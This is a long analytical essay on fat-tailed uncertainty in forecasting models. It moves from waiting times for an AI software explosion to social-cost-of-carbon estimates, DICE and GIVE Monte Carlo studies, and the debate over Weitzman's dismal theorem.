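In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Neither population nor the quality of AI software will become infinite, but the fat tail does not depend on infinite growth. For example, in the feedback equation, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after 0.9T*, where T* is the blow-up time. Because this time is a fixed fraction of T*, it has the same 1/t tail.

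Limits on software improvement cut off the long tail of times to a tenfold speed-up. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must rise by a factor of 10^(1/ε), which is about 370 at ε = 0.39 but 10^20 at ε = 0.05. Suppose software can improve by a factor of 10^11, roughly the median ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, and r stays constant until software reaches that ceiling. Any draw with ε below 1/11 then hits the ceiling before the growth rate has risen tenfold. The remaining draws all reach a tenfold speed-up within 64 months, with a mean of about 18 months. The draws that would have reached it very late now never do, so the share of all draws that never reach it rises from 26% to 35%.

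Growth in hardware shortens the waits themselves. A software explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips by definition, but according to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI more than doubled its computing power in a year. If computing grows at a rate h, research labour grows even when software stands still, and the blow-up time becomes

T = ln(1 + λhT*)/(λh)

The logarithm turns the 1/t tail into an exponential one. Suppose computing doubles every year and λ is 1.40. Among draws with r above 1, the chance of waiting more than five years falls from 15% to about 0.6%, and the mean wait falls from infinity to about 14 months. This version assumes that more chips simply mean more automated researchers, so it ignores shortages of data and of time for training runs.

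Delays have the opposite effect. Ord points out that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the duration of each trip round the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for the feedback equation, showing that growth never reaches infinity in finite time if new software takes any fixed time to reach the automated researchers. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means that the total number of doublings in software quality also doubles over that period. The period is inversely proportional to the logarithm of r, so it too becomes very long when r is close to 1.

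A planner with a finite horizon can also make the mean finite by counting any wait that runs past the horizon as ending at the horizon. Without hardware growth, the mean wait in explosive draws is then 25 months for a five-year horizon, 31 months for ten years and 51 months for a hundred. The mean depends mostly on the chosen horizon, while the conditional median is 17.3 months in all three cases.

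AI can improve quickly even if the blow-up is far off or never comes. At r = 1, software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months and is about 10,000 times higher after five years. Even at r = 0.727, the bottom of the 90% interval, it rises about 100-fold in that time, although the equation produces no explosion at that value.

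## The social cost of carbon: how much a best-guess climate model leaves out

Climate economists compared best-guess runs with sampled ones long before anyone did so for AI takeoff. The output they care about most is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge climate policies. If the figure is $50, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions brings $50 million in benefits.

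An integrated assessment model calculates the social cost of carbon in four steps, set out in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022). Projections of population and economic output give a path of emissions. A climate model turns the emissions into concentrations, temperatures and sea levels. Damage functions convert those changes into monetary damage. Discounting then reduces all future damage to a single present value. The modeller repeats the run with a small extra pulse of emissions, and the social cost of carbon is the increase in discounted damage divided by the size of the pulse.

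### Five uncertain parameters in DICE

William Nordhaus's DICE model, which dates from around 1990, is one of the most widely used models of this kind. Its standard version is a best-guess run that sets every uncertain parameter to its mean. In *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2016) compared that run with one that accounts for uncertainty in five areas: productivity growth, the damage from a given amount of warming, the carbon cycle, how quickly carbon use per dollar of output falls, and climate sensitivity.

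He estimated that a full Monte Carlo simulation would need about ten million runs, too many for his software. He therefore split each parameter's distribution into five equally likely parts, took one value from each part, and ran all 3,125 combinations in about two hours. To check this shortcut, he fitted a polynomial to the results and sampled it a million times. The two methods gave practically identical means, and their standard deviations differed by at most 3%.

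These are his results for a world with minimal climate policy, in 2010 dollars:

| | Best-guess run | Median | Mean | Best guess relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 (°C) | 4.10 | 4.08 | 4.22 | 3% too low |
| Carbon dioxide in 2100 (parts per million) | 827 | 830 | 970 | 15% too low |
| World output in 2100 ($ trillion) | 759 | 766 | 1,433 | 47% too low |
| Climate damage in 2100 (% of output) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 11% too low |
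| Social cost of carbon in 2015 ($ per tonne) | 30.0 | 25.2 | 34.5 | 13% too low |

The mean social cost of carbon is 15% above the best guess, but the median is 16% below it. The middle 90% of parameter combinations give values from $5 to $100, a spread much larger than either gap.

### Why the cost moves and the temperature hardly does

World output in 2100 has the largest error because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 85 years becomes 5.4 times as large. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the economy becomes either 2.3 or 12.3 times as large, for a mean of 7.3. The mean growth rate is still 2%, but mean output is 36% higher than if the rate were certain to be 2%.

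Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds the same amount of heating, so warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration. This largely offsets the compounding of economic growth. Very fast growth also starts to exhaust fossil fuels, which limits how much further growth can add to emissions. From the slowest fifth of Nordhaus's combinations to the fastest, typical output in 2100 rises nearly 30-fold, while warming rises only from 3.3°C to 5.3°C. The best guess of 4.1°C is close to the middle of that range, so the slow and fast cases nearly cancel in the average.

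In DICE, damage again curves upward, because the share of output lost to climate change is 0.227% times the square of the warming, T, in °C. The mean of T² is the square of the mean of T plus its variance. Warming has a mean of 4.22°C and a standard deviation of 1.12°C, so the mean of T² is 17.8 + 1.3 = 19.1, while the best-guess run uses 4.10² = 16.8. Multiplying by 0.227% gives the two figures in the table, an average loss of 4.3% and a best-guess loss of 3.8%. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from the variance, and the rest from the small difference between mean and best-guess warming.

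Productivity growth adds to the gap in the social cost of carbon. Slow growth raises the cost from the best guess of $30 to $53, while fast growth lowers it only to $27. Fast growth leads to more emissions and damage, but it also makes future people richer, and DICE gives less weight to a dollar lost by a richer person.

The damage coefficient, the 0.227% in the formula, is the largest source of spread in the social cost of carbon, but uncertainty about it barely changes the mean because it multiplies damage directly. That uncertainty does lower the median, because the lowest of the coefficient's five values cuts damage to less than a third, while the highest roughly doubles it at most. The parameters that widen the range most are therefore not necessarily the ones that make the best-guess run wrong on average.

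The 15% leaves out the extreme outcomes behind the economist Martin Weitzman's theorem about fat tails, because the highest climate sensitivity in the grid is about 4.5°C. It also leaves out variation in the preferences behind the discount rate, which Nordhaus treats as fixed because he considers them a matter of values rather than uncertain fact. The choice of discount rate changes the cost far more than propagating the other uncertainties does. The best-guess cost is $19 at a constant discount rate of 5%, $72 at 3% and $111 at 2.5%.

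### Six models with the same three uncertainties

A Monte Carlo simulation of one model cannot show whether another model would give a different distribution. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues therefore applied the same uncertainties to six integrated assessment models, including DICE, in *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (2015). They chose population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity because all six modeling teams could vary them.

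Some of the models were too slow for thousands of runs. Each team instead ran its model at five values of each parameter, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs, once without climate policy and once with a rising carbon tax. For each model and output, the researchers then fitted a response surface, a simple formula that imitates the full model:

Y = a + Σ bᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

Here Y is the output, the u's are the differences between the three parameters and the model's central values, and the second sum includes their squares and pairwise products. The formula reproduced more than 99.5% of the variance in 2100 warming across the grid. Sampling it a million times takes very little computing.

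Averaged across the models, median warming by 2100 is 3.8°C and the 95th percentile is 5.5°C. Uncertainty about the parameters accounts for 94% of the variance, and differences between the models' mean results account for the other 6%. This counts against the common shortcut of collecting best-guess results from several models and treating their disagreement as the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the six models' mean results is 0.21°C, a quarter of the full standard deviation of 0.84°C.

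Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that the models' central results may be close partly because the teams adjusted their models after taking part in earlier comparisons. When models differ in how strongly they respond to a parameter, the paper's method also counts that difference as parameter uncertainty. An extra degree of climate sensitivity, for example, adds two and a half times as much warming by 2100 in some models as in others.

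The finding also fails for the social cost of carbon, which only three of the models calculate. Differences between models account for four-fifths of its variance, though the exact share depends on the method. A simple split of the variance, using the means and standard deviations that Nordhaus later tabulated, gives about 6% for temperature, which matches the published figure. For the social cost of carbon, it gives only about half, which is still a large share. The three models' mean costs are $22, $15 and $3, mainly because they use different assumptions about damage. Sampling population, growth or climate sensitivity within one model cannot reveal that disagreement.

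*Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a much larger collection of 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Discounting and the parameters of damage functions account for only 35% of the explained variance in these estimates. Most of the rest comes from model structure, such as whether climate damage lowers output once or permanently slows economic growth.

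### Whether takeoff models would give the same result

Takeoff models are probably more like models of the social cost of carbon than models of temperature. Climate models share well-tested physics and have to fit the same temperature record, whereas takeoff models have much less in common, and the disputed parts of their equations can determine the result. For example, Li and colleagues' distribution gives a 74% chance of a software explosion, but the chance is zero if extra research labour cannot make up for scarce computing at all.

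If a forecaster considers these two versions equally likely, the overall chance of an explosion is 37%, and the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. The difference between the two versions accounts for 0.137 of that, or nearly 60%.

Comparing takeoff models in the same way would also be harder. The climate teams could not find a measure of technological change that meant the same thing in every model, so they matched the models on growth in output per person instead. Two teams dropped out because they lacked time or could not easily build the test parameters into their models. Takeoff modellers would have to agree on what "returns to research" means, since different authors apply it to training efficiency, the efficiency of running AI, or effective compute as a whole.

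The response surface would also need to change. A quadratic formula works for the climate models because their outputs change smoothly with the three parameters. No quadratic can approximate the waiting time for a software explosion, which grows without limit as the returns to research fall toward 1. Modellers could fit the surface to a smoother output, such as the logarithm of software efficiency after one year, or use many more runs near the threshold.

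Such surfaces can be inaccurate even for climate models. When Gillingham and colleagues compared their method with a million runs of one full model, FUND, the standard deviations were off by about 1% for most outputs but by 44% for damage. Their grid also stopped at the 83rd percentile of productivity growth, so they had to extrapolate the results for faster growth. In a takeoff model, the corresponding region would contain the fastest takeoffs, which forecasters most want to get right.

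### A planner who knows the answer in advance

DICE can also compute a climate policy, the path of emissions that an imaginary planner would choose to maximize the welfare of present and future people. Many economists have studied policy under uncertainty by drawing a set of parameters, computing the best policy for them, repeating this for many draws, and averaging the policies.

The problem is that the planner in each run already knows the true parameters. Suppose a town expects a flood of either two or four metres, with equal probability. A planner who knew the height would build a wall to match. The average of the two walls is three metres, which is too low for the large flood and higher than needed for the small one, so a town that has to build before it knows the height should never choose it.

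In *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) point out that the only uncertainty in such an exercise is the modeller's, about which run to believe. They describe two better methods. The planner can choose either the single path of emissions that gives the highest average welfare across all the draws, or a rule that sets emissions each year according to what has happened so far. The second method, called dynamic programming, allows for learning but needs far more computing, because the value of a decision today depends on the best decision in every situation that might follow.

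Averaging the policies recommended by separate model runs can also give inconsistent results. In DICE, eliminating all emissions in the first period would cost 7.41% of output, and the cost of a smaller cut is proportional to its size raised to the power 2.6. If one run recommends a 20% cut and another a 60% cut, the average cut is 40%, which would cost 0.68% of output. But the two runs' average spending is 1.04% of output, so no single policy matches both averages. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, found that averaging can make uncertainty appear to justify a stricter policy by one of these measures and a looser policy by the other, and can even get the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong.

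Uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the best carbon tax in two models where the planner accounts for it when setting policy. Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, rebuilt a simplified DICE with dynamic programming and found an increase of $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon, or about $5 to $11 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Their planner never learns, because the model draws a new climate sensitivity every year. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, let the planner learn from observed temperatures and found an increase of about 25% in today's best tax.

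The effect depends on where the uncertainty enters the equations. In the version of DICE that Crost and Traeger used, output after climate damage is

Y/(1 + bT^k)

where Y is output before damage, T is warming, b is the damage coefficient and k, normally 2, controls how steeply damage rises. Output after damage is a convex function of b, so uncertainty about b slightly raises its average and lowers the best tax. Uncertainty about k has the opposite effect. If k is equally likely to be 1.65 or 2.35, the average of T^k is 7% higher than at k = 2 for 3°C of warming, and 20% higher for 6°C. The best tax rises substantially. An earlier DICE study had sampled b but not k, and so had included the kind of damage uncertainty that hardly matters.

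Averaging does not always mislead, though. In Crost and Traeger's 2010 paper, the averaged tax path was "surprisingly close" to the path chosen by a planner who faced uncertainty about climate sensitivity, with or without uncertainty about k. Nordhaus tested the problem in DICE with 32 combinations of extreme parameter values. When the planner would not learn the parameters until 2050, the best carbon price for 2015 was $36, about 6% above the $34 from averaging. Learning them in 2015 instead was still worth $3.7 trillion. He cautions that sharp discontinuities in the climate or the economy could change the result.

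The objection also applies only to models in which someone makes a choice that depends on the uncertain parameters. For the minimal-policy case, Nordhaus assumes that learning has no effect on climate policy, so the $34.5 mean does not depend on a planner who knows how damaging emissions are. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has no planner, so the objection does not affect it either, but it does affect GATE. A Monte Carlo simulation of GATE with its default planner would average the investments of planners who each know how hard AGI is to train, including some who spend enormous sums, certain that it will pay off.

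### When a mean is not enough: certainty equivalents

A planner facing uncertainty may care about more than average damage. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain loss is the sure loss that people would consider just as bad. It can differ greatly from the mean if the loss tends to come when people are poor.

Consider two equally likely futures. In the poor one, people are as rich as today and an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $300 of damage. In the rich one, they are five times as rich and it does $100 of damage. The mean is $200. In DICE, the value of an extra dollar falls with the power 1.45 of consumption, so a dollar in the rich future counts for only 5^(−1.45), or about 10 cents. The certainty equivalent D, paid in both futures, then satisfies

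D × (1 + 0.097) = 300 + 100 × 0.097

which gives $282, close to the worst case. If the larger damage falls in the rich future instead, the certainty equivalent is $118, although the mean is still $200. The difference comes entirely from the correlation between damage and wealth, which a modeller loses by averaging the damage first and discounting it at a fixed rate afterwards.

Both patterns are plausible for climate change. Faster growth brings more wealth and more warming, which lowers the certainty equivalent. If severe warming makes people much poorer, that raises it. In Crost and Traeger's model, raising the planner's risk aversion from zero to 9.5, a value based on financial markets, barely changed the best policy. This is probably because their uncertain parameters change consumption by only a few per cent, so the planner has little reason to fear being poor. Risk aversion could matter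 more in a model with catastrophic damage.

### Which numbers governments and researchers report

The US government's Interagency Working Group, which began publishing official estimates in 2010, combined three models and published the average cost at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, plus the 95th percentile at 3%. For emissions in 2015, the average at 3% was $38 and the 95th percentile was $109, in 2007 dollars. Gillingham and colleagues quote both figures but call the $38 a median, an error that matters because the mean and median can differ widely in distributions this lopsided.

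This format separates the choice of discount rate, which is partly ethical, from uncertainty about damage. The three averages show how the result changes with the discount rate, and the 95th percentile shows how bad the damage could be at one of those rates. But the format gives no low percentile, and readers could mistake the spread of the three averages for the uncertainty about damage. In practice, most people quoted only the average at 3%, which had reached $51 by 2022.

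Rennert and colleagues built the GIVE model to carry uncertainty through all four steps. In each of 10,000 runs, it samples population, economic growth, emissions, the climate's response, and damage to health and agriculture. It also ties the discount rate to economic growth in that run, so damage counts for more in poorer futures. Their preferred mean estimate is $185 per tonne in 2020 dollars, and 90% of the results lie between $44 and $413. They report the mean because cost-benefit analysis adds up expected benefits.

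GIVE's mean is more than four times the $44 that an earlier version of DICE gives, but most of the increase does not come from propagating uncertainty:

| Change to the calculation | Social cost of carbon ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|
| DICE with its original settings | 44 |
| New climate model, sampled economic and emissions projections, and growth-linked discounting that starts at 3% | 59 |
| New damage functions | 80 |
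| Discount rate that starts at 2% instead of 3% | 185 |

Propagation enters mainly in the second row, along with other changes, and together they raise the result by only 34%. The lower discount rate multiplies the result by 2.3.

The choice of summary statistic matters even more for the literature as a whole. In Moore and colleagues' collection, the median published estimate is $39 and the mean is $132, even after they remove the most extreme 0.1% at each end. The upper tail is so heavy that the variance appears infinite, although the mean is finite. When they surveyed some of the studies' authors, respondents put the average published estimate at $60, less than half the actual average. The respondents' own best estimates averaged $142.

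Moore and colleagues then used a machine-learning model to reweight the published estimates towards the model structures and discount rates that the respondents preferred. The resulting distribution has a mean of $284, and 90% of it lies between $32 and $874. The mean is higher than every official government estimate, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 update. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the Interagency Working Group and withdrew its estimates by executive order.

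## The dispute over fat tails in climate economics

Nordhaus's calculation of a 15% increase in the mean social cost of carbon left out the most extreme values of climate sensitivity. Since 2009 economists have argued about what happens when a model includes them. If the worst outcomes are bad enough and likely enough, they can determine the whole mean or leave the model without a finite one.

### Why estimates of warming have a long upper tail

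A doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but warming causes further warming. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, use f for the share of the final warming that comes from such feedbacks. The final warming is then

ΔT = 1.2/(1 − f)

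An f of 0.50 gives 2.4°C of warming, 0.65 gives 3.4°C and 0.80 gives 6.0°C. Both steps raise f by 0.15, but the first adds 1.0°C and the second adds 2.6°C. Symmetric uncertainty about f therefore produces a distribution of warming that is skewed toward high values.

Studies of climate models typically put f at about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If f is normally distributed, the median warming is 3.4°C, the same as in a best-guess run. The chance of more than 4.5°C is 26%, and the chance of more than 10°C is nearly 4%. At high values of ΔT, the chance of exceeding ΔT falls only in proportion to 1/ΔT, as with the waiting times for a software explosion, so the mean warming is infinite.

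Roe and Baker argued that better measurements of the feedbacks would do little to rule out warming just above the range that scientists considered likely. Under their formula, halving the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C at 18%, because as much probability moves into this band from higher temperatures as moves out of it to lower ones.

### Objections to the normal distribution

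The normal distribution gives some probability to values of f at or above 1, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Baker call these values unphysical. Such values make up only 0.4% of the distribution at a standard deviation of 0.13, but 4% at 0.20. Values just below 1 cause the infinite mean, and the data on f provide little information about them, so a modeller who chooses a normal distribution is mostly assuming the far tail.

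The formula also treats f as constant, although feedbacks could weaken or strengthen as the planet warms. Roe and Baker estimated that two such effects would lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02, and that changes would have to be about 25 times as large to remove the skew. Others continued to question the skew, and Roe and Armour (2011) re-examined the assumptions behind it.

Hannart (2009) disputed the pessimistic conclusion, finding that a narrower range for the feedbacks narrows the range for warming almost in proportion. Both claims can be true, because they concern different measures. When the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C stays the same, but the width of the middle half of the distribution shrinks from 3.1°C to 1.4°C. The chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2%.

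Later evidence favours the more hopeful view. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. Its 2021 report narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C by combining evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and the physics of individual feedbacks. The corresponding range for f shrank by about half, from 0.40–0.73 to 0.52–0.70. If the newer range contains 66% of a normal distribution for f, the chance of more than 10°C is about 0.2% rather than 4%. The mean is still mathematically infinite, because the distribution gives some probability to values of f just below 1.

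### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A long tail in the distribution of possible temperatures matters to economists only because of the harm that extreme warming would do. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much society should pay to protect itself against catastrophe. His model compares the present with a time about two centuries from now.

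Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set to 1. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much as it would be today if consumption falls by half, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls by 99%.

Suppose the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, s. The uncertainty multiplies the expected value of the extra unit by exp(½η²s²), which is finite but grows quickly with s. With η = 2, the multiplier is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, and about 3,000 when s is 2.

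Nobody knows s, so Weitzman imagines that people estimate it from n observations, which could stand for n scientific studies. Before they see any data, their probability density for s falls as s^(−k). After they see the data, it falls as s^(−(n+k)) for large s. More data makes it fall faster, but still only as a power of s, while the multiplier grows exponentially.

If n + k is 30, each doubling of s far out in the tail cuts its probability density about a billionfold. Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the multiplier only 400-fold, but doubling it from 4 to 8 raises it by a factor of more than 10^41. The average value of the extra unit over all possible values of s is therefore infinite, however large n is. The result also holds for distributions other than the normal, even one whose shape would rule out extreme losses if people knew its width.

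Weitzman prevents the infinity by putting a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life used in safety regulation, but for a whole civilisation. The more people would pay to avoid a small risk of catastrophe, the higher λ is and the lower the floor. His theorem is that, as λ grows without limit, so does the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

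The argument needs five assumptions:

- Society judges outcomes by expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability.
- The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Climate change could push consumption arbitrarily close to zero.
- People learn the spread of outcomes only from limited data, and nothing they know beforehand makes a very large spread less likely than a power of s would.
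- The value of one guaranteed extra unit is a good guide to how much society should spend on climate policy.

### Does the value of consumption rise without limit?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that placing unlimited value on avoiding catastrophe leads to absurd choices. If the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, Weitzman's utility function implies that it should pay even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−20) or smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

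Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, denies the same assumption and works out the consequences. In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. He compares two distributions for warming, both with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. One is exponential, with a thin tail, and the other is a Pareto distribution, with a fat one. He then assumes that an extra unit of consumption stops gaining value once warming passes some cutoff. With η = 2, his formulas give these expected values, measured against a value of 1 in a world without warming:

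| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

Any cutoff removes the infinity. If the cutoff is below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution even justifies more spending on climate policy than the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed distribution puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that the fatness of the tail alone settles little, and that economists should consider the whole distribution and how harmful each outcome is.

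In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the critics into three groups and finds that only the objection to the utility function survives when the model is extended. He shows that a more general family of utility functions keeps the answer finite and makes policy fairly insensitive to the tail for plausible parameters. Someone must still decide how bad society should consider the worst outcomes, which he treats as both an ethical and an empirical question. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough, since some ways of combining individual preferences still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society.

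### Is the tail fat enough?

Nordhaus also denies that the tail is as fat as the theorem requires. He proposes an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data from Vostok in Antarctica. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide gives a sensitivity of about 11°C, after an adjustment for the stronger warming near the poles. This is a reasonable ceiling because warming also releases carbon dioxide, which makes the regression overstate the sensitivity.

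A ceiling on temperature makes the expected loss finite, but it does less to pin down how large that loss is, because nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do to the economy. Weitzman had already argued that damage at high temperatures is so uncertain that the harm would be practically unbounded even with a limit on warming.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In data like these, the chance that output falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is roughly proportional to c^a, so a smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. He found an exponent of about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a typical value, he calculated that expected utility theory would break down only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered unrealistically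 high.

That threshold looks too high by one, because he estimated the exponent from cumulative probabilities but put it into a formula for probability densities. With the matching formula, the value of an extra unit becomes infinite once η reaches a, so the threshold is 3 for a typical fall and 2.4 for the worst ones. Pindyck puts the usual estimates of η between 1.5 and 4. The historical record therefore doesn't rule out the dismal result, but it is weak evidence either way, because the most extreme falls in the data all come from Liberia and no country's collapse closely resembles the effects of 10°C of global warming.

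Weitzman's tail is also fatter than any that Nordhaus fitted, because it applies to the logarithm of consumption. The infinity then appears at any positive level of risk aversion. Nordhaus replies that this is one more special assumption, and that scientists form their beliefs from physics and other knowledge, not just from samples of data. A prior that gives very large values of s a low enough probability makes the answer finite. But Weitzman points out that the answer then depends on how the prior treats those values, and no data can check that.

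Nordhaus's criticism of Weitzman's temperature figures is stronger. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies to get a 5% chance of more than 7°C. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, averaging their 95th percentiles gives the small study far too much influence. The correct method is to combine the distributions first and then take the percentile. Weitzman also added 0.067 to the feedback factor f for carbon released by thawing soils. This has little effect near the middle of the range, where it raises 3.4°C to 4.2°C, but in the tail it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. His estimate of a 1% chance of more than 20°C therefore depends heavily on one small, uncertain correction.

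### Is the theorem about policy at all?

In a 2014 note on the theorem, John Horowitz and Andreas Lange question whether the value of one extra unit of consumption can determine how much to spend in total. The first guaranteed unit can be infinitely valuable even if the hundredth is not, because after the first few units nobody faces zero consumption.

Suppose, for example, that future consumption has a 99% chance of equaling today's and a 1% chance of being zero, and that people today can set aside part of their own consumption and be certain it will reach the future. With η = 2, the first unit set aside has infinite value, but the best share to set aside is only 13%. If the chance of zero consumption is 0.1%, the best share is 6%.

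So the objection refutes the view that society should spend almost everything on preventing climate change, which Weitzman says he never recommended. The tail still matters, because even in this example a catastrophe with a 1% chance is the reason for most of the saving. Climate policy is also less reliable insurance than a guaranteed transfer, because cutting emissions does not ensure that anything survives in the worst case.

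Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't include policy, even though an outcome matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If no available technology could deflect the largest asteroids, their enormous expected harm would be irrelevant to how much to spend on deflection. Millner accepts that such objections are valid against the original model but thinks an extended model could meet them. The objections seem weaker for climate change than for asteroids, because lower emissions do reduce the chance of extreme warming.

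### How the answer depends on the cutoff

Weitzman calls the infinity "a side show" in his 2011 reply, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Critics can remove it by bounding utility, cutting off the distribution or changing the prior. But the finite number they get depends on where and how they do this, and he considers this lack of robustness the real problem.

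His own 2009 example shows how strong the dependence can be. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and η is 2. The share of consumption worth paying to remove that risk is then qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability:

| λ, as a multiple of annual consumption | Lowest possible consumption, relative to today | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
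| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83%, and the other rows follow from the same formula. A λ of 100 is roughly the value that safety studies imply for one person's life. It should presumably be higher for a civilisation, but nobody can say whether ten or a hundred times higher.

The thin-tailed models also have hidden cutoffs. In DICE's damage function, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. Weitzman notes that a loss of this size two centuries from now would be equivalent to lowering annual economic growth from 2% to 1.9%. Nordhaus never meant the function for such temperatures, but a model that uses it there can hardly produce a catastrophe, however fat the tail of the warming distribution is.

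The same problem affects Monte Carlo simulation. Weitzman argues that a simulation of climate policy must include outcomes in which people lose 99% or more of their consumption, and that ordinary sampling will rarely draw them. An outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 will be absent from about nine in ten simulations with 10,000 runs. He suggests sampling the worst scenarios more often. The modeller must then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

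### False precision and the case for the models

Pindyck does not think better sampling would fix the models. In 2010 he wrote that he knew of no data that could test one distribution for warming against another, and that most Monte Carlo studies vary the parameters while treating the equations as known. He went much further in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), arguing that modellers choose the discount rate and the damage function more or less arbitrarily, and that integrated assessment models then make these guesses look scientifically precise. He would rather have economists ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is and what it would cost, then use the answers in calculations simple enough for readers to see the guesses.

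Gillingham and colleagues defend probability distributions that rest on judgement. They argue that nobody can observe how often the world's population grows at a given rate over a half-century, but an informed scientist can state a range and be equally willing to bet that the outcome will fall inside or outside it. These probabilities are degrees of belief, not frequencies. Despite his criticism, Weitzman also wants to keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way of organising information.

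The defence works well for the middle of a distribution but less well for the tail, because someone who can sensibly bet at even odds may have no basis for choosing between a probability of one in a thousand and one in a million. Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor consider the models inadequate for extreme risks, according to The Intercept, and Stern and Stiglitz say that nobody should pretend to know the probabilities.

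Pindyck's alternative has the same problem, since the experts he would ask lack the same data. Its advantage is openness, because a reader can easily question a stated 2% chance of catastrophe but may not notice that a damage function has ruled one out.

### What to report when the mean is useless

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree about climate policy, but they recommend much the same check, which is to include ever rarer events in the analysis and see whether the answer settles. Nordhaus uses the example of a building code that keeps houses a minimum distance from an earthquake fault. Suppose the distance is 100 metres when the planner considers only earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%. The planner then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance soon settles, the tail matters little. If it settles slowly, the tail is important but the analysis still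 works. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance to report.

Checking how much a result changes with the cutoff on warming is more informative than asking whether a mean is infinite. With Roe and Baker's numbers, the mean warming is infinite. If we leave out the runaway cases and count anything above a cutoff as equal to the cutoff, the mean is 4.0°C for a cutoff of 10°C, 4.2°C for 20°C and 4.6°C for 1,000°C, so a forecaster could safely report "about 4°C". But in Pindyck's fat-tailed example, the expected value of extra consumption more than triples when the cutoff rises from 10°C to 50°C, so any single figure would mainly reflect the choice of cutoff.

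Modellers can also estimate how quickly the tail thins out. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, use an estimator of the tail index, the power at which the chance of exceeding a value shrinks as the value grows. The mean is finite if the index is above 1. The estimate describes only the tail of the model's results, so it cannot reveal a catastrophe that the model's equations exclude.

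Quantiles can be calculated without choosing a cutoff for the tail. Roe and Baker's distribution has a median of 3.4°C, and 90% of it lies between 2.1°C and 8.8°C, whatever the shape of the tail above 8.8°C. Exceedance probabilities, such as the 26% chance of more than 4.5°C, don't require a cutoff either, and they are often what a decision-maker needs. Pindyck argues that if everyone agreed that warming above 10°C would be a catastrophe and had a significant probability, the case for acting would not require a utility function.

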